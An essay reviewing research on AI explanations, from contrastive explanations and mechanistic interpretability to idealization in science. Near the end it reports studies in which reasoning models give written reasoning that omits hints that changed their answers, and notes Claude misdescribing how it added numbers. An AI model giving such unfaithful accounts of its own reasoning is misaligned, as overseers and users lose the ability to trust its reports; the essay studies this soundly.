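Ada can tell the clerk that she is thinking of Ben, but a computer program that gives advice often has to guess what the user would have done instead. Many explanation methods use the model's own second choice as the foil, though the user may never have considered it. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried predicting the user's choice and explaining why the AI's was better.

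Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people. One of them, Natalie, is 62 and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes exercising indoors in a group. The AI suggests pilates. An ordinary explanation, which the researchers call "unilateral", lists everything in favour of pilates, including its low intensity and the group classes. The contrastive explanation presents resistance training as the choice many people would make and compares pilates with it. According to this explanation, resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. It leaves out what the two have in common.

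Buçinca and colleagues predicted the foil with a simple model trained on the choices of other laypeople. A second model, trained on an expert's choices, supplied the AI's correct suggestions and the reasons for preferring them. GPT-4 turned the reasons into prose. The AI was right in 71.4 per cent of cases, while unaided people were right in about 30 per cent. When the AI was wrong, it suggested a mistake people were likely to make themselves.

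Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 American adults online and analysed the results of 628. Each participant completed five tasks alone, 14 in one of five conditions, then five more alone. The last five tasks tested whether participants had learned to choose well. The table gives the average share of correct answers in those tasks, adjusted for how well people did at the start.

| Help during the 14 middle tasks | Correct afterwards, without help |
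|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| AI suggestion with a unilateral explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice, made beforehand | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% |

Participants who saw contrasts with the predicted choice learned significantly more than those who saw unilateral explanations. The difference was 8 percentage points, or less than half a question out of five (0.35 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.60). Buçinca and colleagues also report that the contrasts didn't make decisions less accurate while people had the AI's help.

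After correcting for the number of comparisons, Buçinca and colleagues found that people who saw unilateral explanations, the usual kind, didn't learn significantly more than people who had no AI. Contrasts with the participant's own choice didn't produce significantly more learning than unilateral explanations either (a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.40).

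The experiment was based on the idea that an explanation works best when its foil matches what the recipient was thinking. The recipient's own choice should then be the ideal foil, so the null result for those choices is a problem for the idea. One possible reason for the result is that participants whose own choices served as the foil got a unilateral explanation whenever they agreed with the AI, so they saw fewer contrasts. They may also have disliked being corrected after making up their minds. They felt less competent and less autonomous than participants who saw a predicted foil. But the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they learned, so we can't conclude that a predicted foil teaches more than a real one.

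The comparison with random foils best tests whether the choice of foil matters, because the explanations looked the same in both groups. The predicted foils did better by 6 points, but this difference was only marginally significant. So a contrast with a likely mistake probably teaches people more than a unilateral explanation, but it is less certain that anticipating the mistake causes the benefit. The contrastive explanations were also more selective, and they put two options side by side, which may have made people think harder.

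The comparisons with the group that had no AI need some caution. Buçinca and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20 per cent or kept choosing the same exercise, but they describe this rule only for the groups with AI help. If they kept such participants in the group without AI, its average would look worse than it should. This wouldn't affect the comparison between contrastive and unilateral explanations. The study measured learning only within a single session.

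The experiments described so far give less support to counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. Buçinca and colleagues note that people often confuse these with contrastive explanations. The two are easy to tell apart when there are many possible outputs, as with the seven exercises. When there are only two, as with a loan decision, "Why refused rather than approved?" and "What would have led to an approval?" can be answered with much the same information. Hase and Bansal's Decision Boundary method gave counterfactual explanations, and it didn't clearly improve participants' predictions.

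One possible reason is that a counterfactual explanation usually describes only one of several changes that would have worked. If the bank tells Ada only how much debt to pay off, she won't know that staying longer in her job would also have worked, or why the man with debts of 50,000 got his loan.

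## Whether a complete description of the internals yields understanding

If a selective explanation can mislead Ada, the bank could try giving her a complete one. For a neural network, it could print every weight and every value the network computed from her file. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that researchers can already read all the weights, repeat every operation and inspect any activation in networks that recognise images or play Go. But nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels able to say how such a network chooses one Go move over another, except by pointing to the numbers.

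Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a neural network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn in their courses how that code works. The trained network has millions of weights and is much harder to follow than the code that created it.

### Tic-tac-toe and Go

Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference by compressibility, which is roughly how short a description can be and still serve its purpose. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. A list of all the games would be complete, but most people would learn more from the rules.

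Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. To estimate the number of reasonably probable games, Lillicrap and Kording assume 800 moves with 100 options each, which makes 100^800, or 10^1600. Suppose a player learns something that rules out half of these games. That leaves

$$\frac{10^{1600}}{2} \approx 10^{1599.7}$$

and the player has hardly made a dent.

A large number of possible games doesn't rule out a short description of good play. In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps, and with enough heaps there are more possible games than in any estimate for Go. Yet a short rule based on binary arithmetic finds a winning move whenever there is one. Lillicrap and Kording make a better argument, that the rules of good Go play are "heavy tailed". After someone has learned any small number of them, the remaining rules still contain a lot of information about how to play better.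 They note that people have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, without much success. This suggests that no short description exists, but can't show it.

They expect image recognition to resist compression too, because the world is full of peculiarities. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that knows about balloons has to store them. At the time, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of images, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't understand the compressed versions either.

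Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how networks learn. The architecture, the measure of error, the learning rule and the optimisation method can all be written as short equations. Someone who knows them can build systems for new problems, whereas someone who has only a trained network can do little except run it on its original task. But most of the information in a trained network comes from its data, and they concede that nobody could convey the data so that another person could grasp it as a whole. The training setup is also the same for every move the network makes, so it can't explain why the network made one move rather than another.

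They leave open whether anyone will do better. Researchers might find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, or prove that people can't understand these networks.

### A chip with nothing hidden

Kording had already tested some of neuroscience's methods on a system that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), he and Eric Jonas simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They could observe all 3,510 transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and they analysed the results as they would recordings from a brain.

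"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes a test in which researchers disabled a chip's transistors one at a time and checked which of three games still started. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors belonged to general-purpose circuits, such as those that add numbers, which the games used differently. A researcher who had only the test results might wrongly conclude that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. The paper's other methods also found real patterns in the data, but none recovered how the chip processes information.

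Three games are a small sample of what the chip can do, and testing more programs might have exposed the mistake. Still, the experiment shows that complete data and the ability to intervene don't guarantee understanding. Engineers understand the 6502 because they can divide it into registers, adders and a clock. Nobody designed the parts of a trained network this way, so researchers have no list of components to start from or check their results against.

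### How much detail a peg needs

In an example from Hilary Putnam, a square peg one inch on each side won't go through a round hole one inch across. The peg's diagonal is about 1.41 inches, so it is too wide for the hole. Someone could also describe the position of every molecule in the peg and the board. The outcome would follow from that description too, but a reader might never notice that the peg would still be too wide if its molecules were arranged differently inside the same shape.

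Critics of mechanistic accounts of explanation say that mechanists must prefer molecular-level explanations, because their view implies that more detail is always better. *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, by Krickel, de Bruin and Douw, describes Carl Craver and David Kaplan's reply that completeness is relative to a contrast. On this view, an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another is complete when it includes all the details relevant to that difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver also grants that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be very unwieldy.

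Krickel and Matej Kohár turned this idea into a procedure. Suppose someone asks why a neuron's signal always peaks at 30 millivolts rather than higher. We identify the mechanism that produces the actual peak and all the mechanisms that would produce a higher one. We then compare the actual mechanism with the most similar higher-peak mechanism and keep only the differences that all the other higher-peak mechanisms share, so we discard a feature found only in mechanisms that peak at 35 millivolts.

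If Ada asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her, the procedure requires comparing her with every possible successful applicant. Their incomes, debts and years of service vary, and all they share is a score of at least 5. So the complete answer is that her score was below 5. This answer contains nothing irrelevant, but it hardly helps her decide what to do. She would get a more useful answer by narrowing the comparison to applicants like Ben.

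A contrast also doesn't settle which terms an explanation should use. Franklin-Hall's *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* compares several true models of how a neuron passes on a signal. The textbook model mentions membranes, channels and sodium ions. Another describes the process atom by atom, which she calls a zooming error. A third divides the neuron into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next, which she calls a carving error. Both flawed models describe real causes, and she argues that mechanists haven't given a principle that excludes them. Krickel and colleagues would choose the terms that best capture what the contrasting mechanisms have in common, which often favours abstract terms such as "synchronised". That helps exclude the atom-by-atom model, but researchers may not know whether a neural network's individual units are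 natural parts or arbitrary ones, like quarters of a neuron.

In *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, the philosopher Bradley argues that leaving details out can add information. He divides an explanation into a base, which states particular facts, and a link, which is a conditional that connects those facts to the outcome. Suppose Bob coughs and annoys an orchestra conductor. The link "If someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" gives more information than "If Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed", because it covers everyone else as well. Similarly, "If an applicant scores below 5, the bank refuses" gives an applicant more information than a rule about people with exactly her income, debt and service.

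Some general terms are not informative in this way because they only rename the thing to be explained, as "pruritus" renames itching. Molière's doctors said opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power," which just means a power to put people to sleep.

Bradley takes the opposite view of the base. He thinks more information always makes an explanation objectively better. He accepts that an explanation of Socrates' death improves if it mentions that he held the cup of hemlock in his left hand, because someone might believe in a god who saves right-handed drinkers and would need to know which hand he used. Craver and Kaplan would leave out the hand unless the contrast made it relevant. The dispute matters less to anyone explaining things to Ada, since Bradley agrees that extra detail can make an explanation less useful to the person hearing it.

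A full list of a network's weights is as informative as a link can be, in Bradley's sense, because it implies what the network will do with every possible input. But nobody can work out what the network will do from that list without a computer, so a person needs a link that is both general and short.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found one for a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their network adds modulo 113, as if on a clock face numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 makes 37. The network has more than 200,000 weights, but its method fits on a page:

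1. It places each number on a circle. On the simplest such circle, neighbouring numbers are 360/113 or about 3.19 degrees apart, so 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 at 159.3.
2. It adds the two angles. The result is 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn and another 117.9 degrees.
3. For every possible answer *c*, it turns back by the angle of *c* and checks how close it gets to zero. The number 37 is at 117.9 degrees, so it fits exactly.

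*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the last step as undoing the rotation. The network works with sines and cosines instead of angles, and adds two angles by using identities such as

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

One circle wouldn't be enough in practice. The number 38 misses by only 3.19 degrees, and the cosine of 3.19 degrees is 0.998, barely less than the 1 that 37 receives. The network therefore uses five circles, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. Its score for each answer *c* is approximately

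$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where *a* and *b* are the inputs, *k* takes those five values, and each α is a weight. If all the weights were 1, the correct answer would score 5. The score for 38 would be 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97 = −1.97, so the network could easily tell the two apart.

This formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the error on new sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The part the formula leaves out therefore seems to be mostly noise, at least for this task.

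Anyone who can add can predict the network's answers, so a forward simulation test would be of little use here. With the description, a reader can also predict what happens inside the network and what will break if someone changes it.

It also helped to explain the network's training. The network trained on only 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorised their answers, but it did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly learned to answer those too. Researchers call this "grokking". Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, they could track them through training. The method based on circles had developed gradually, and the sudden improvement came later, while training was removing the memorised answers. Lillicrap and Kording expect the training rules to be easier to understand than the result. In this case researchers knew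 the rules from the start but had to understand the result before they could explain what had happened during training.

The description may not hold for other networks that do the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews findings that other architectures use many more frequencies and that changing the training settings can produce different mechanisms. Its aim is to find a more abstract algorithm that the networks share.

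Networks that multiply modulo a prime number looked much less compressible, because they seemed to need all the frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had been using the wrong kind of Fourier transform, one suited to addition. With a transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies matter, and the network can be seen to reduce multiplication to addition by using exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, after which they repeat. Since 4 is the fourth power and 6 is the third, adding the exponents shows that their product is the seventh power, which is 3 again. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, because 24 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. So a network can look incompressible because researchers are describing it in the wrong terms.

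### Shorter proofs

Researchers can also test a short description by trying to prove something with it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.9 per cent of the time on average, and they all used much the same method. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and then copies what it attends to. Shown 10, 12, 40 and 41, it attends mostly to 41.

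Gross and colleagues wanted to prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. A proof that relies on knowing how the network works can skip most of these cases, but it has to assume that whatever the description leaves unexplained behaves in the worst possible way.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
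|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Divides the network into three paths and checks each | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also uses the method by which the network finds the largest number | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column is the measure of understanding, which is roughly the number of quantities the proof must still deal with because the description doesn't settle them. A lower number means more understanding. Across the 102 kinds of proof tried, shorter proofs generally went with more understanding.

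The guarantees got weaker as the proofs got shorter, even though the networks' accuracy had not changed. Small unexplained errors in different parts of a network rarely all push in the same direction, but the proof can't rule that out. Gross and colleagues expect such errors to be a major obstacle to short proofs about other networks too. A proof's length also means little without its guarantee, since an empty proof is enough to show that accuracy is at least zero.

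The word "understanding" is a little misleading here because the measure doesn't test whether anyone understands the description. A description could leave few dimensions unexplained and still be too technical for most people to follow. The measure does show how much of the network a description leaves out, which researchers could easily overlook if they only asked whether the description made sense to them.

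### Large models

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) tries to trace the steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, takes from a prompt to an answer. Its "attribution graphs" show which features influence one another along the way. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas contributing to the answer "Austin". Replacing these with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

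The researchers report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. That figure is partly a self-rating, because the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, although they also tested their accounts by changing the features. It also comes from a single model released in 2024, so it may not hold for the larger models of 2026. The 2026 account of multiplication covers its network much more fully, but that network was trained on one narrow task.

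In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large models probably have no short, faithful description. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that people can work with may have to fit into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, a billionfold reduction. If that much compression were possible, they suggest, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model instead. They add that compression loses unusual cases, where safety problems often arise.

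Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a disappointing record. Some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave almost the same results after researchers had replaced layers of the network with random values. Researchers spent months tracing the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla involved in a single task, but their account worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many units, much as meteorologists study weather systems without following each molecule of air.

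Their argument about size works for the small networks. The ones that pick the largest of four numbers have a short description, and a programmer could replace any of them with a line of code. But most people who want an explanation want to know about one output or one kind of behaviour, and a short description of that can be accurate even if the whole model has no short description. Ada could work out how much debt to pay off from a formula that was exact only for people with her income and service. A monitoring team that had to anticipate every dangerous output would need more than such descriptions, so the point about unusual cases is harder to answer.

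The failures show that several methods were unreliable, but they can't show that models have no short descriptions, and the multiplication case is a reason for caution. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, wrote in 2025 that interpretability won't reliably detect deceptive AI by itself but is still worth having as one safeguard among several.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever point out that people explain their own actions without knowing what happens in their brains. A woman can explain that she took an umbrella because she expected rain, and a list of her neurons wouldn't make this easier to understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott note, however, that drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over another, and they see little reason to expect more from AI systems.

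Both observations seem right, but the umbrella explanation works because people already know that beliefs and desires are a good guide to what other people do. Researchers would have to check whether they are also a good guide to what a network does. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude said it had carried the 1, as children learn to do at school, but the attribution graph showed one set of features estimating the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit.

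### Showing people more or less

Some experiments have varied how much people see of much simpler systems. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people different explanations of a program that recommended music. Those who received more complete explanations, which covered more of how the program worked, tended to understand it better. They also thought the explanations were more worth the effort of reading. The study had too few participants to measure the size of any effect reliably, but it suggests how people use explanations.

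Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran much larger experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either how it worked or only its predictions. Those who saw how the two-fact formula worked were better at predicting its output. But seeing how a formula worked didn't make people more likely to follow it when that would have helped, and it made them worse at noticing when it was badly wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

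The two studies are consistent with each other. Kulesza and colleagues mainly tested what people knew about the program, while the apartment experiments also tested whether people could spot a program's mistakes. Someone busy working through a formula may well overlook that an apartment has one bedroom and three bathrooms.

Later work suggests that the effort of checking an answer matters more than the amount of information. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which a total of 731 people were asked to solve mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice much easier to check. When checking the advice took about as much work as solving the maze, people had little reason to check.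 Leaving information out may also help, as it perhaps did in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with exercise advice.

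## Whether an explanation must be accurate to give understanding

An explanation can leave out a lot without saying anything false. Many scientific explanations, however, include assumptions that scientists know are false. Philosophers call these idealizations, and they disagree about whether idealizations contribute to understanding or only help people reach the truths that do. Researchers in explainable AI have a similar dispute, because many of their methods describe a network as if it were something much simpler.

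### Molecules without size or attraction

The ideal gas law relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of a gas:

$$PV = nRT$$

Halving the volume of a fixed amount of gas at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure. To explain why, physicists treat the molecules as points that take up no room and neither attract nor repel one another, though this isn't true of any real gas.

Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, show what the false assumption does in the derivation. If the molecules don't interact, each of them can be anywhere in the container, whatever the others are doing. The number of states open to one molecule is then proportional to *V*, and for *N* molecules these numbers multiply. So *Z*, a weighted count of the states open to the whole gas, is proportional to $V^N$, and the law follows:

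$$P = kT\,\frac{d \ln Z}{dV} = \frac{NkT}{V}$$

(*k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *Nk* equals *nR*.) If physicists included interactions, they would have to replace $V^N$ with an enormous sum over the positions of all the molecules at once, which would make it much harder to see why the volume matters as it does. The assumption that molecules don't interact also conflicts with the rest of the theory, since molecules have to interact a little before a gas can settle into a state with a definite pressure and temperature.

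The van der Waals equation puts the size and attraction of the molecules back in, using two constants, *a* and *b*, that differ from gas to gas:

$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 0.998 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 0.994 bar, a difference of less than half a per cent. If we compress the same gas into half a litre, they give 49.9 and 40.0 bar, so the ideal gas law's result is about 25 per cent too high. The ideal gas law also can't explain why carbon dioxide turns liquid under enough pressure, because that depends on the attraction between molecules, which the law leaves out.

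### Which parts have to be true

The serious disagreement is about whether the central parts of an explanation must be true. The strictest possible view is that people understand a subject only if everything they believe about it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* points out that, by that standard, an expert who was wrong about one minor detail would not understand her field.

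Kareem Khalifa's 2017 theory requires, among other things, that an explanation be at least approximately true and that it cite something that makes a difference to the outcome (Hubert and Malfatti, 2023, *Towards Ideal Understanding*). Khalifa treats idealizations, which are deliberately false assumptions, as scaffolding that helps people reach such an explanation. Michael Strevens thinks they also convey something true. On his view, a physicist who sets the attraction between molecules to zero tells the reader that attraction makes no difference to how the pressure of a thin gas depends on its volume.

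Catherine Elgin holds that an explanation can give understanding even if its central claims are false. She gives the example of a second grader who believes that humans descended from apes. Strictly speaking, humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that wasn't an ape, but the child understands evolution better than someone who thinks humans didn't evolve. Elgin says much the same of Copernicus, who thought the earth moved around the sun in a circle. One reply is that the child's understanding comes from the part she has right, which is that humans descended from other animals.

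There is a different reply to another of Elgin's examples, the ideal gas law. Duncan Pritchard points out that people can use the law without believing it is true, so they may have no false beliefs about gases. According to the encyclopedia, a scientist who mistook the idealization for a fact would understand gases less well.

Potochnik argues in *Abandoning Veritism* that idealizations help understanding because they are false. Fleisher (2022) retells one of her examples, about vampire bats, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. A bat that has fed will share blood with one that hasn't, which is odd if natural selection rewards competition. Biologists explain this with a repeated game between two bats, in which sharing benefits both in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, so how well a trait spreads depends only on how much it benefits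 the bats that have it. With realistic genetics, the explanation would apply to fewer cases, and the benefit of sharing would be harder to see among the details.

Potochnik also points out that scientists keep using idealized models after more accurate ones become available, and that they use different models of the same thing for different purposes. She argues that if explanations aimed only at truth, scientists should be trying to remove the false assumptions from their models.

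Doyle and colleagues, who include Khalifa, also defend useful falsehoods, so he has argued on both sides. The claim they defend is that some falsehood provides understanding, and that neither dropping it nor replacing it with something more accurate would lead to better understanding. The second condition is harder to settle. Someone who knows the van der Waals equation can also explain why gases condense, and so has more of the abilities on Hills's list. Someone who uses the ideal gas law can see what will happen without an exact calculation, which is what de Regt asks for. Which of them understands gases better depends on how much weight one gives to each criterion.

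The two sides are closer than this suggests. Potochnik still thinks explanations must meet some standard of accuracy, and she expects the ideal gas law itself, unlike the assumption about molecules, to be approximately true of real gases. Doyle and colleagues concede that it sounds incoherent to say that a house burned down because of faulty wiring but the wiring wasn't faulty, though they reply that scientists may use "because" differently from other people. That may be so, but the reply wouldn't cover explanations given to a bank's customers. The fire chief could simplify his account of how a bad wire starts a fire, but he couldn't blame the wiring for a fire that an arsonist had started.

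### Approximate explanations of a black box

Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* makes the best-known case against approximate explanations of AI systems. If a simple explanation matched a complicated model on every input, people could use the explanation in place of the model. So if the model is still needed, any simpler explanation of it must be wrong for some inputs. If an explanation of a model that screens applicants matches the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about one applicant in ten, and an applicant has no way of knowing whether it is wrong about them.

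Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models that people can read directly. She says these models are usually not much less accurate when the data consist of meaningful categories, such as income and debt. In one of her examples, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

Other critics call approximate explanations "fool's gold" because they give people the false impression that they understand a system. As Fleisher reconstructs the objection, such an explanation works differently from the system and doesn't always agree with it, so it probably gives people little understanding of it. He accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows, because the ideal gas law has the same two defects and still helps people understand gases.

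Fleisher compares idealized scientific models with LIME, which makes many altered copies of an applicant's file, runs the network on each one, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies most like the original. He finds three benefits of idealization in LIME. The formula is simple enough to follow. It gives some features a weight of zero, which indicates that they made no important difference. And it considers only small changes, which are the ones an applicant is most likely to be able to make.

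The comparison is weakest where it relies on the reader to recognise an idealization. Physicists know that molecules attract each other, so they don't take the gas law's zero literally, and they know roughly when the law stops working. If Ada sees a zero next to "debt", she will probably conclude that her debt doesn't matter. The bank may not know how much her file could change before the formula failed. Fleisher also concedes that LIME and similar methods often disagree about which features mattered most, and that successful uses may be rare now.

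He proposes to judge these explanations as we judge scientific models, by standards such as how well they predict. This is easier for networks than for bats, because a bank can test an explanation on as many altered files as it likes. His proposal is a good answer to the objection that an approximate explanation can't produce understanding. But it doesn't refute Rudin's practical advice, and he partly agrees with her, since he thinks there is strong reason to use a readable model wherever it is about as accurate. If the bank's formula predicted defaults as well as a network did, the bank would have no good reason to switch to the network and explain it with LIME.

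### Reasons in place of mechanisms

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) defends putting intelligibility ahead of completeness and fidelity to how a system computes. He is concerned with people who want to judge whether a decision was justified. In his example, a council bans tall buildings because it wants to protect the area's recreational facilities and believes the ban is necessary. Residents would learn more from being told these reasons than from seeing scans of the members' brains before the vote. If people accept such reasons from officials, Zerilli argues, they should normally accept them from machines that do the same work.

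He says the explanation must be brief and must let people predict the system's decisions at least as well as they can predict officials' decisions from the officials' stated reasons. A few reasons can be enough to make such predictions. One American tool that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime uses 137 variables, but researchers could predict its results from the person's age and number of previous convictions.

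The comparison with officials may set the standard too low. Zerilli concedes that people's stated reasons may rarely let anyone predict what they will decide. If so, a machine could meet his standard with reasons that are nearly useless.

Zerilli also describes cases in which reasons aren't enough. A system might find that patients with asthma recover unusually well from pneumonia. A doctor who learned only this could conclude that asthma protects people, when the more likely reason is that hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. The explanation would be true of the system, but the doctor would need to know more before acting on it. Engineers who have to repair a system also need a deeper explanation.

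### When a simplification misleads

A simplification misleads when it is false about what the recipient asked. Ignoring the attraction between molecules does no harm when explaining why squeezing a thin gas raises its pressure, but it ruins an explanation of why the gas turns liquid. Doyle and colleagues give the example of liquid helium. If physicists treat it as a gas whose particles don't interact, they can correctly predict that it will turn into a superfluid, but they get a temperature of 3.3 degrees above absolute zero instead of the real 2.17. The false assumption helps someone who asks whether such a change could happen, but misleads them about the temperature.

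The small network that the bank might use in place of its formula shows how this could affect Ada. It adds income to income − 3 × debt + years, counting a negative result as zero, and approves a total of at least 5. Ada's total is

$$4 + \max(0,\; 4 - 6 + 1) = 4 + 0 = 4$$

If Ada pays off 3,000 of her debt, the expression in brackets is still negative, so her total stays at 4. A method that looked only at small changes would therefore report that income mattered and debt didn't. But if she paid off 7,000, her debt would fall to 1.3, the bracket would rise to 1.1, and she would get the loan with a total of 5.1. So the report that debt didn't matter, though accurate for every file close to hers, would be false about what she most wants to know.

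Zerilli considers a tool that scores offenders on their age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. Someone then explains a high score by citing the offender's race. Zerilli thinks this explanation is somewhat misleading, because the tool never used race, but still valuable if it predicts the scores. Both judgements make sense, depending on what the offender wanted to know. The explanation wrongly suggests that the tool would have scored someone of another race differently even if they had the same age and record, but it could correctly suggest that the tool tends to give higher scores to people of the offender's race.

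Fleisher, who is generally tolerant of falsehoods, sets a similar limit. If a bank justifies a refusal by saying that the applicant's income was too low, he thinks income must actually have driven the decision. Otherwise the bank hasn't respected the applicant's right to an explanation, however well she understands what it told her.

### Faithful or merely plausible

People can't tell whether an explanation is accurate by how convincing it sounds. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished two properties that researchers often confused. A faithful explanation accurately reflects how the system reached its output, and a plausible one convinces people. Asking people to rate explanations, or comparing them with reasons people would have given, measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought that researchers should measure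 faithfulness by degree, because a perfectly faithful explanation is probably unattainable.

An implausible explanation can be more useful than a plausible one. LIME's inventors trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which the wolves usually stood in snow. LIME showed that the classifier was relying on the snow. An explanation that pointed to the animals' ears and muzzles would have seemed more plausible but hidden the fault from the developers. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about the opposite case, in which a judge believes a plausible but inaccurate account of why a system rated a defendant as dangerous.

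Zerilli thought people could safely assume good faith in the classifiers he discussed, since these were too simple to have hidden motives. Modern language models can write out their own reasons, but those reasons may leave out what changed the answer, even if the model has no motive to deceive.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning included something that had influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether the hint appeared in its written reasoning. It appeared 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1, on average across six kinds of hint. Written reasoning that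 left out the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that included it.

If someone asked one of these models why it chose one answer over another, the main reason to give would be the hint, because the model had answered differently without it. Most of these accounts therefore fail to answer that question, although everything else in them may be sound. Newer models have replaced both of those tested, so the percentages shouldn't be taken to describe models in 2026.

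The result also depends on the kind of hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a follow-up later in 2025 with hints that were too complicated for a model to use without working through them in writing. The models' reasoning nearly always showed that they had used the hint. This suggests that written reasoning is more reliable when a model needs it to reach the answer.

### Experiments with incorrect explanations

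Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* and find that few studies had directly tested whether people understand less when an explanation is inaccurate. Several had measured trust. In some of these, explanations increased trust even when they were wrong, while in others nonsensical explanations reduced it.

Three studies compared correct explanations with deliberately incorrect ones. Morrison and colleagues asked people to identify birds with an AI system's help, and incorrect explanations made them less accurate, especially if they weren't experts. Spitzer and colleagues found a similar effect for architectural styles, and people who had seen incorrect explanations also did worse when they later worked alone. Cabitza and colleagues reported similar results for logic puzzles. But all three studies measured how well people did the task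 with the AI's help. An incorrect explanation could lower that score by making people distrust good advice, whether or not it changed what they understood about the system.

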